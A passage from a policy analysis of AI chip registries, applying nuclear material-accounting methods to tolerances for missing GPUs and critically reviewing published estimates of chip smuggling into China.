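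The table sorts the errors from the weapons and firearms records by cause and gives a likely equivalent for AI chips.

| Cause | Example | What it affects | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keying | Staff typed one calibre as ".9", ".9mm" or ".9m" | One record | A mistyped serial number |
| Scanning | One barcode produced ten serial numbers | A small group | One scan of a board counted as a check of all eight GPUs |
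| Late posting | The database team overlooked an email | A whole shipment | A server maker's file that nobody loads |
| Wrong parent | A weapon was in another weapon's container | One item, or everything in a box | A tray that a technician moved to another rack |
| Duplicate | The register made a second record after a detail changed | One item | A repaired module that someone registers as new |
| Shared edit | Changing one firearm's record changed all those on the same form | A whole form | Selling one server moves the whole invoice to the buyer |

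A single error rate doesn't distinguish between the entries in the third column. If 0.5 percent of a million chips have a false gap, the cause could be 5,000 separate typing mistakes or about 70 files that were never loaded, each covering a rack of 72 chips. Resolving the typing mistakes would take thousands of enquiries, while resolving the missing files would take about 70. A registry should therefore measure its errors per delivery as well as per chip. Clustering also affects how large a tolerance an auditor should allow.

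### How many flagged chips are really diverted

Even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than true ones, because properly held chips greatly outnumber diverted ones. Suppose a registry covers one million chips, and comparing it with other records flags 90 percent of the diverted chips and, because of ordinary errors, 0.5 percent of the properly held ones.

| | If 1 percent are diverted | If 0.1 percent are diverted |
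|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Diverted chips flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
| Properly held chips flagged | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Total flagged | 13,950 | 5,895 |
| **Diverted share of flagged chips** | **65 percent** | **15 percent** |

The comparison is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has a tenth as many diverted chips and nearly the same number of false alarms. An agency that opened a criminal case over every flag would be right about two times in three in the first column and less than one time in six in the second.

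Both accuracy figures are assumptions and may be optimistic. If paperwork resolved three in four mismatches, as it did for the firearms dealers, a false-gap rate of 0.5 percent would mean a rate of 2 percent before anyone requested the paperwork. In the DoD OIG sample of recent deliveries to Ukraine, 7 of 173 weapons (4 percent) had no inventory information, and all seven had come through third countries. If the false-gap rate were 4 percent, the diverted share of flagged chips would fall to 19 percent in the first column and 2 percent in the second.

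The 90 percent detection rate assumes that diversion usually leaves a gap in the records. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators produced matching records and replica machines to prevent such a gap. If the comparison caught only 10 percent of diverted chips, and the false-gap rate were again 0.5 percent, the shares of flagged chips that were actually diverted would be 17 and 2 percent. Worse, the comparison would miss the other 90 percent of diverted chips.

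### Choosing a second check

Investigators can check the flagged chips again to raise the odds that a chip still under suspicion was diverted. If the second check leaves a share s of the diverted chips and a share f of the properly held ones under suspicion, it multiplies those odds by s/f. In the first column, the odds start at 9,000 to 4,950, or about 1.8 to 1. A check with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 multiplies them by 4.5, to about 8.2 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.

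The table compares five possible checks. The 25 percent for paperwork comes from the firearms register, and the other values of s and f are invented.

| Second check | Diverted chips still flagged (s) | Properly held chips still flagged (f) | Diverted share, if 1 percent are diverted | Diverted share, if 0.1 percent are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult a copy of the same database | 95 percent | 90 percent | 66 percent | 16 percent |
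| Ask the holder for paperwork | 50 percent | 25 percent | 78 percent | 26 percent |
| Wait 30 days for late entries | 100 percent | 40 percent | 82 percent | 31 percent |
| Ask the repair centre or carrier | 90 percent | 20 percent | 89 percent | 45 percent |
| Make the chip sign a fresh challenge on site | 99 percent | 2 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

The electronic test raises the shares most. A rightful holder can nearly always pass it unless the chip is in transit or out for repair, while someone who has sold the chip cannot. Paperwork raises them much less because a smuggler can forge it. In this example, it clears half of the diverted chips, which investigators then drop. Checking against a copy of the same database barely raises the shares.

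Reducing false gaps would improve the accuracy of the flags more than better detection in the first comparison would. Raising detection from 90 to 100 percent would catch more diverted chips, but their share of the flags would rise only from 65 to 67 percent, or from 15 to 17 percent. Halving the false gaps would raise the 65 percent share to 78 percent and the 15 percent share to 26 percent.

Testing every flagged chip would take up to 13,950 tests, covering 1.4 percent of the stock, so it makes sense to start with an easier check, which is to wait for late entries. In the first DoD OIG sample, every late entry with a known transfer date arrived within 27 days. If a 30-day wait cleared 60 percent of the false gaps, the rate assumed in the table, it would cut the number of tests from 13,950 to 10,980 when 1 percent of chips are diverted, and from 5,895 to 2,898 when 0.1 percent are. Waiting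 also gives a smuggler another month to move the chips or prepare an explanation, so investigators should probably skip it when a whole delivery to a new company is missing.

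## How large an unexplained discrepancy to accept

Some chips will usually remain unaccounted for after late paperwork arrives, and a regulator has to decide how many to accept before investigating. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since at least the 1970s, and their method can be applied to chips with a few changes.

### The material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For each site, or part of a site, its inspectors calculate

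unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments and documented losses − closing count.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* calls the result "material unaccounted for". A positive result means material seems to be missing, and a negative one means there is more than was recorded.

A false entry in any term can bring the result to zero. The glossary's concealment methods include overstating shipments or discards, borrowing material from another site for the inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Similarly, a chip owner who sells 300 chips and reports them as scrapped will have records that balance perfectly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prevent this by counting every broken chip as a working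 one until officials certify its destruction.

Even honest nuclear operators rarely get a balance of exactly zero. Nobody can count plutonium dissolved in acid, so operators weigh it, take samples and estimate how much is stuck in the pipes. Inspectors combine the errors in these measurements into a standard error, which is the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement errors alone would produce. The IAEA expects this standard error to be about 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 percent at a waste store.

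An alarm threshold is a multiple of the standard error. At three standard errors, a common choice in statistics, measurement error alone causes a false alarm in about 1 in 740 balances.

That threshold depends on how well the operator can measure, not on how dangerous the material is. The IAEA expresses the danger in "significant quantities", each the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. If a plant reprocesses 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a standard error of 1 percent, that error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An annual balance would trigger an alarm only if at least 240 kilograms were unaccounted for, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

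### Bulk material and countable items

The IAEA expects an unexplained difference of zero for material in individually identifiable units, such as the fuel assemblies at a reactor. Any other result points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that someone should investigate. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the same rule. Only bulk material, such as liquids and powders, is expected to show a difference.

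Finished chips are items rather than bulk material, because each has a serial number and none is lost to evaporation or left behind in pipes. But the classification also depends on the records. The IAEA counts small fuel pellets as bulk material when nobody identifies them individually, and chips would fall into the same category in a registry that lists only the number of GPUs at each site. Dies still in the factory are also closer to bulk material when an auditor has to estimate the yield.

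The items counted must also stay intact. A server can lose a GPU during a repair and keep the same serial number, so the balance should be in GPUs or modules instead of servers.

People counting chips still make mistakes, but these are easier to correct than errors in weighing plutonium, because a missed chip is still in its rack and someone can go back and scan it.

### A worked case

Suppose a cloud company starts the quarter with 100,000 registered chips. It receives 20,000, and its shipments and documented losses come to 18,500, so it should have 101,500. A count finds 101,200:

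100,000 + 20,000 − 18,500 − 101,200 = 300 unexplained.

Suppose also that the count misses each chip with a probability of 0.1 percent, which is lower than most of the measured error rates for weapons and shop stock. It should then miss about 102 of the 101,500 chips. If the misses are independent, their standard deviation is

√(101,500 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 10.

The 300 missing chips exceed the expected number by 198, or about 20 standard deviations. Chance is not a plausible explanation.

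The result changes if mistakes affect whole racks, for example because a technician skips one or a rack's file fails to load. The company has about 1,410 racks of 72 chips. If the count has a 0.1 percent chance of missing each rack, it still misses 102 chips on average, but it misses them 72 at a time. This multiplies the standard deviation by √72, to about 85 chips, so the same excess is only 2.3 standard deviations.

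| | Independent errors | Errors in whole racks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses | 102 | 102 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 85 |
| Excess, in standard deviations | 20 | 2.3 |
| Alarm threshold (expected misses plus three standard deviations) | 132 | 358 |
| Real loss with a 95 percent chance of causing an alarm | 47 | 397 |

The gap of 300 is far above the first threshold and below the second. If errors are rack-sized, a thief who took 250 chips would have about an even chance of not triggering an alarm.

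The figures in the right-hand column are approximate because the bell curve fits poorly when the count misses only one or two racks on average. Four missed racks account for 288 chips, so the count would have to miss at least five to leave a gap of 300 or more. A direct calculation gives a probability of about 1.5 percent, so an honest company with quarterly counts would have a gap this large about once in 17 years.

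The auditor can tell which column applies by sorting the missing serial numbers by rack. If they fill four racks with 12 left over, someone should check those four racks. If they are scattered over hundreds of racks, skipped racks cannot be the cause, and the lower threshold applies. Better still, staff can count the racks separately before they scan the chips. Counting 1,410 racks is much less work than scanning 101,500 chips twice, and it removes the errors that raise the threshold from 132 to 358.

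### A significant quantity of chips

An alarm threshold for chips, like one for plutonium, shows only what the count can detect. A regulator also needs to know how many missing chips would matter, and this depends on what the rules are meant to prevent.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. It would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a calculation. By their estimate, 16 H100s would need 731 days to reach that limit, which makes about 11,700 chip-days. The number of H100s that could reach it in T days is therefore

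N = 11,700 / T.

Some laws impose duties on developers at higher compute thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 10²⁵ FLOP for the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP for a California law. The table applies the formula to all three thresholds.

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 32 |
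| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | 3,200 |

The 300 missing chips could pass the treaty's limit in 39 days but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator enforcing the treaty should treat their loss as an emergency, while one concerned only with the largest models could give the company time to look for them.

The acceptable discrepancy also depends on the time between counts. If a regulator counts chips once a year, 32 missing H100s could pass the treaty's limit before the next count. With counts every 90 days, it would take 130. The IAEA similarly plans for faster detection of material that can be converted faster. It estimates that turning plutonium metal into a bomb component takes 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months.

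These figures assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed in a single place. They also apply only to H100s, so a tolerance should be set in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. Otherwise an owner could lose 300 of the newest chips under a limit meant for older ones.

### Percentages, fixed numbers and running totals

A fixed percentage tolerance, though perhaps simplest for a regulator, would allow larger unexplained discrepancies at companies with more chips. A tolerance of 0.3 percent would just cover the 300 chips in the worked case, but at a company with ten million chips it would cover 30,000, more than twice the number needed for a 10²⁶ run in 90 days.

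Counting errors don't justify such a large allowance. If errors are independent, a stock 100 times as large makes the standard deviation of the total error only ten times as large, or about 100 chips instead of 10. The average number of missed chips grows in proportion to the stock, but a recount finds most of them. A missing chip is also just as dangerous when its owner has many others. Scher and colleagues make this point about the world's chips, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share of the total.

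If each owner may lose a fixed number of chips, the total allowed loss grows with the number of owners. With a limit of 130 chips each, 100 companies may lose 13,000 between them, and a large owner can gain extra allowances by splitting into subsidiaries. It seems better to set a limit for the whole country first, divide it among the owners, and treat companies under common control as one.

Neither kind of limit catches someone who takes a few chips at a time. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, as opposed to abrupt diversion, in which a large amount is taken at once. Protracted diversion is a particular problem because nuclear accounts start each period from the last physical count. If the company in the worked case did the same, it would start the next quarter with 101,200 chips, and the missing 300 would drop out of the calculation.

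A running total can reveal small, repeated losses by adding up the unexplained differences from every period. Suppose an employee steals 15 chips a quarter, and each count has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 chips. Each quarterly balance depends on an opening and a closing count, so its standard deviation is 10 × √2, or about 14 chips. The average number of chips missed in each count cancels out, and the alarm threshold is 43 chips. A loss of 15 has less than a 3 percent chance of triggering an alarm in any one quarter. Over three years of separate quarterly checks, the chance of any alarm is only about one in four.

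Most counting errors cancel in the running total, because a chip that the March count misses looks like a loss in March and a gain in June. Only the errors in the first and latest counts remain, so the standard deviation stays at 14 while the number of stolen chips grows by 15 a quarter. By the fifth quarter, 75 chips are missing and the chance of an alarm is about 99 percent. If the errors affect whole racks, the threshold is about 360 chips and the thief would need six years to reach it, which is another reason to count racks separately.

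### Chips made before the registry began

The error in the first count stays in every later running total. For a new registry, this error could be large, because companies bought millions of chips before anyone had to register them.

An opening figure that is too high makes the registry show a loss that never happened, while one that is too low lets the owner sell undeclared chips without creating a discrepancy. For example, a company that owned 105,000 chips at the start but declared 100,000 could sell the other 5,000 and still pass every count.

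Sales records can reveal an understatement of this size, but they don't show how many chips have since been scrapped. Rahman cites figures from Meta, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs in constant use have about 17,500 failures a year. Many of these end with a repair or involve a part other than the GPU. If between a tenth and a third of them led to a scrapped GPU, the fleet would lose between 1,750 and 5,800 GPUs a year, a range more than ten times as wide as the gap in the worked case.

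In *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in compliance hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose starting a first census with chip makers' records and any existing government registries. They expect very high coverage to be fairly easy, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips and already keep records for export control. Perfect coverage would be much harder, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records.

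Scher and colleagues would have officials monitor the largest sites first, starting with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, with 16 to 100, would take up to two years. Governments could also buy broken chips and offer cheap electricity to owners who move working ones to a monitored site. The draft's main text gives countries only 120 days to find every covered cluster, which isn't entirely consistent with this schedule.

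A registry could limit the damage by keeping two accounts. The account for chips made before the registry began would need a generous tolerance, at least until owners had searched their storerooms and found what receipts they could. Chips registered at the factory would go in a second account, which would start with a stock of zero and so could have a strict tolerance from the first day. The older account would matter less each year as its chips wore out, but it would remain a concern for some time because, as Rahman points out, developers can combine old, unregistered chips with new ones in a single training run.

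### Limits in existing proposals

The proposals for censuses and treaties contain several limits, but none of them is a number of chips that an owner may lose.

| Proposal | Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Countries register and monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | A smaller cluster would need about two years or more to reach the banned level of training |
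| Rahman | The same, plus any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory | Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which helps in training across several sites |
| Aarne and Petrie | Unaccounted computing power falls to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips | Searching further would add little |
| Scher and Thiergart | Too few unverified chip-hours remain at a known data centre for a violation | The limit follows directly from what the agreement bans |

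The most specific figure, 16 H100-equivalents, is the size threshold for registering a cluster. It doesn't mean that an owner of 100,000 chips may lose 16 of them. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals, and partly because clusters below 100 chips are already hard to find. They would let the treaty's governing body lower the threshold, perhaps to 8. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty still uses 16.

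This limit is weak because someone can own many small clusters. The draft forbids networking them to get around the rule, but enforcing that requires finding them. Rahman calculates that two clusters of 16 H100s, with $1.6 million of hardware in total and linked over an ordinary internet connection, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within two years. Thirty-four clusters of 16 GH200s, a related Nvidia chip with more memory, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP for about $31 million. The proposed memory limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half but would not prevent it.

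Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) offers the most useful basis for a tolerance, although it gives no figure. Under its test, each data centre that inspectors already know about would have to show that its remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. A regulator could extend the test to missing chips, since all of their computing time is unverified. This would be the same calculation used for the table of significant quantities above. Registered chips whose owners won't show what they are running add to the same total, so the more of these there are, the fewer missing chips a regulator should accept.

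### The case for zero tolerance

Nuclear practice seems to support a tolerance of zero, since chips are items and the IAEA expects no unexplained difference for items. Export law also supports zero, because one chip in the wrong hands can be enough to break a rule. A thief could also use a published tolerance to decide how much to take. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes hiding a theft within the expected measurement error of a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, and an employee who knows that the alarm is set at 132 chips can hide a theft by taking fewer.

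The main objection is that a count of 101,500 chips with an error rate of 0.1 percent produces about 102 false losses every quarter. The government has limited capacity to pursue them. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. Strict penalties could also make the records less accurate. If every missing chip led to a fine, a site manager who couldn't find a chip would have a good reason to enter a plausible location and hope to find it later.

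Supporters of a tolerance can also argue that an imperfect check can still be useful. Avellar considers a method worthwhile if it makes evasion more costly, even if a determined smuggler could get past it. Ansari argues similarly about chip security, drawing an analogy with IAEA inspections to recommend hardware that reveals tampering over hardware that prevents it.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The IAEA's rule for items requires someone to investigate a difference, which may mean only rechecking a serial number, but does not treat the difference as proof of theft. A chip regulator could likewise require owners to look for every missing chip and apply the tolerance only to those still missing afterwards. If a second scan also misses 0.1 percent of the chips it looks for, independently of the first, it has about a 90 percent chance of finding all 102 that the first scan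 missed, and it will very rarely leave more than one. The tolerance then has to cover only rare cases, such as a module that someone threw away without a certificate, so it can be a small number that counts towards a running total.

### From a query to suspended shipments

The response can become stricter as the innocent explanations run out. The table continues the worked case with invented results.

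| Step | Result | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial count | | 300 |
| Query | A repair centre confirms that it has 70 of the chips | 230 |
| Recount | Staff find 102 chips that the scanner missed | 128 |
| Inspection | Inspectors find a rack of 72 in an unregistered hall | 56 |
| Suspended shipments | The company receives no new chips until it explains the rest | 56 |

Every difference should prompt a query, because a query takes little effort. The IAEA already sends countries a statement twice a year comparing shipments with receipts, and asks about those that don't match. For chips, a computer could send the list of missing serial numbers on the day of the count. The recount should start with those serial numbers, and someone from outside the site should take part if the gap is above the alarm threshold.

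Before sending inspectors, a regulator can try a remote check. Avellar suggests measuring how quickly chips respond to trusted servers, which shows the farthest away they could be, and following up anomalies with a video tour or a visit. Video is cheaper but easier to fake, including with AI-generated images. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could make the visit, although no accreditation system exists yet. If the company says it has found missing chips, inspectors should have those chips sign a fresh challenge, since a replica could carry a real chip's label.

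The deadlines should reflect the possible harm. Under the treaty's limit, the first three steps would have to take less than 39 days in total, because 300 H100s could finish a banned training run in that time. A regulator worried only about much larger runs could allow a full quarter.

Suspending shipments puts pressure on a company that is still growing. The company in the worked case receives 20,000 chips a quarter, worth about $600 million at $30,000 each, while the 56 missing chips are worth less than $2 million, so it would probably search very hard for them. The regulator should resume deliveries as soon as the company accounts for the chips, or proves that it lost them and fixes the cause, so that an honest mistake doesn't put it out of business.

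A front company that has already bought everything it wants has nothing to lose from a suspension, so the regulator would have to extend the suspension to companies under the same control. It could also ask suppliers to hold other orders from the reseller that handled the sale. Aarne and Petrie describe possible future chips that would stop working unless an authority renewed their licence, and suggest disabling any that are not where the registry lists them. For chips already in use, the regulator would have to give the 56 serial numbers to criminal investigators and ask vendors to watch for them in warranty claims.

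## Estimating total diversion from incomplete records

Nobody can yet count diverted chips from a registry, so researchers add up known cases and estimate how many more there are. The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

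### From twelve cases to a total

Epoch AI starts with twelve cases from indictments and press reports, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the gap at Megaspeed (111,000) make up 89 percent of that total, while one of the smallest cases involves a college student and six chips.

These figures depend on the assumed mix of models as well as the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs are B200s, a Blackwell model worth about 2.5 H100s. If the rest are worth one H100 each, the total is

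50,000 × (0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 110,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI then allows for false or failed cases. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers were diverted to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips were too. The model cuts the remaining total by about 20 percent to account for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that has been discovered.

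The middle of each range gives a rough version of the result. Super Micro contributes 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other ten cases 30,000, for a total of 191,000. With a detection rate of 25 percent,

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

Epoch AI's simulation, which draws random values for every input, has a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

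### The detection rate

The table repeats the rough calculation with other detection rates. The last column assumes that China acquired 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production. This figure follows from Epoch AI's statement that the known cases equal about a quarter of that supply.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's AI computing power |
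|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,530,000 | 56 percent |
| 25 percent | 610,000 | 34 percent |
| 33 percent | 460,000 | 28 percent |
| 60 percent | 250,000 | 18 percent |
| 80 percent | 190,000 | 14 percent |

Every row of the table uses the same evidence, but the estimated total varies eightfold. Smuggling ranges from China's main source of AI computing power in the top row to a modest supplement in the bottom row.

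Epoch AI chose a 25 percent detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites rates of 25 and 33 percent respectively. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. That is a sensible reason to choose a rate above the share of shipments that customs officers stop, but not to choose 25 percent over 50. Tax authorities can check their rates with random audits, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI chips.

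The report is also inconsistent about the range, which is 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 in the main text but 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 in a footnote. The difference affects only the low end of the estimated total, which is a quarter lower using 80 percent than using 60. It is unclear which range the simulation used.

Using one detection rate for every case may be a bigger problem, because a scheme worth billions of dollars is probably easier to notice than a broker with a few dozen chips. If investigators find 60 percent of the large-scale trade and 10 percent of the rest, the rough total falls from 610,000 to about 455,000.

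Luck also affects the estimate when two cases dominate the list. Suppose investigators have exactly a 25 percent chance of finding each large network, and they have found two. The best guess is a total of eight networks. But the chance of finding exactly two would be 21 percent if there were four networks and 13 percent if there were 16, so neither total is implausible.

### A second estimate from resellers in China

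Epoch AI checks the first estimate against a second one based on sales inside China. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

For 2024, the model has 38 to 150 sellers, each with sales of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Using the geometric middle of each range,

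75 sellers × 1,565 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips.

The ends of the ranges are much further apart. Thirty-eight small sellers would move fewer than 8,000 chips, and 150 large ones would move 1.8 million.

For 2025, Epoch AI allows for larger sellers during the months when the United States had banned Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* recounts the Financial Times' finding that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in about three months of that year. One seller reportedly handled $400 million of them.

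The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging the draws pushes the median up.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one model is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either model's. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent. Five of the twelve diversion cases are also on the resale list, so the interval should probably be wider.

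### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates are of similar size. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but the text discusses the Super Micro indictment of March 2026.

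The table mostly follows Epoch AI's comparison. Figures are medians in thousands, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136 (17–772) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169 (66–440) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103 (13–599) | 140 | 159 (64–419) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
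| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452 (194–1,345) | 663 (294–1,593) |

Epoch AI's chip count for 2025 is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its figure for computing power is 54 percent higher because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, each worth about 0.3 H100s. Adjusting for this would reduce the 2024 figure to 103,000 H100 equivalents and ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to 415,000.

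The three estimates do not independently confirm one another. Epoch AI took its seller counts and sales volumes from CNAS. ChinaTalk took its whole 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, and both CNAS authors and ChinaTalk's analyst gave Epoch AI feedback on its work.

Grunewald and Fist did collect some evidence of their own. They found 57 Chinese online listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who disclosed their stock had about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, so

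57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 GPUs.

According to the paper, some listings are probably fake, and large sales probably never appear online. The paper also models a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies act as fronts and send on 40 to 99 percent of the chips they buy. It gives only a 20 percent chance that smugglers used this route alongside the small sellers in 2024.

New information can change these models' estimates substantially. In 2023, the same authors saw a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, but their later estimate was more than ten times that number. The Super Micro news alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

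### Customs data as an outside check

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on press reports. In a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. At $35,000 to $45,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion gap could represent 71,000 to 91,000 GPUs.

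A gap in this direction is plausible if smugglers misdescribe servers when they leave Malaysia and importers describe them correctly in China. Malaysian officers have caught falsely described shipments, including 72 server units declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). But ordinary servers made in Malaysia and reexported through Hong Kong could create the same gap. The data are evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but they don't establish how much was diverted in total.

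### Weak points in the case list

Some of the chips that the Financial Times traced may have come from the Super Micro scheme. Epoch AI averages its two estimates instead of adding them, so this overlap wouldn't count chips twice, but it would make the estimates less independent. Duplicates within the diversion list would be more serious, since each duplicate H100 adds about three to the estimated total at a 25 percent detection rate.

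The largest case also rests on allegations that remain mostly untested in court. Prosecutors specify $510 million of servers that they say reached China. If Epoch AI had counted only those, its rough total would fall from 610,000 to about 365,000. Counting only those would probably be too strict, because the $510 million covers only a few weeks and prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts to run them, while Thailand has a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total.

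Megaspeed's missing chips may never have gone to China. Grunewald reports that Nvidia, after visiting more warehouses, said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. It told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If all of Megaspeed's chips are accounted for, the rough total falls to about 435,000.

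Reports since April suggest that Epoch AI's count may be too low. According to Grunewald, The Information reported that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of the chips came from Megaspeed's purchases. If all 240,000 were missing from Epoch AI's list and arrived before 2026, they would more than double its count of 157,000.

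If the detection rate stays at 25 percent, the discovery of 240,000 smuggled chips means the total must be far larger than Epoch AI estimated. But those chips could also be part of the undetected smuggling already included in the model, in which case the total stays the same and the detection rate rises. The case list alone isn't enough to determine which is true.

Later seizures are less relevant because Epoch AI's estimate excludes attempts known to have failed and stops at the end of 2025. The 50 shipments C4ADS found are too few to change the total much.

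### Nvidia's position and the lack of an official figure

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was a problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The company has also called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

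Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged smuggling for the first time on 3 December 2026, in the Senate, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

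The dispute over scale is partly about what to compare the total with. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. A company with Nvidia's sales might consider the global share small, but the share of China's computing power matters more for a policy meant to limit China's supply.

Neither Nvidia nor any government appears to have published an estimate of total diversion. Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that BIS and the chip companies had no clear understanding of its scale. ChinaTalk has expressed hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power.

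### What serial numbers would replace

With a registry, inspectors could measure the missing share instead of assuming a detection rate. Suppose a registry lists five million chips outside the United States and China. Inspectors pick 3,000 at random and, after checking every innocent explanation, still can't find 60. That is 2 percent of the sample, which implies 100,000 missing chips across the registry. Sampling error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 75,000 to 125,000. The upper end is 1.7 times the lower, compared with 5.5 times in Epoch AI's interval.

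The same sample would also show the detection rate. If 15 of the 60 missing chips had gone to companies already under investigation, the rate would be 25 percent.

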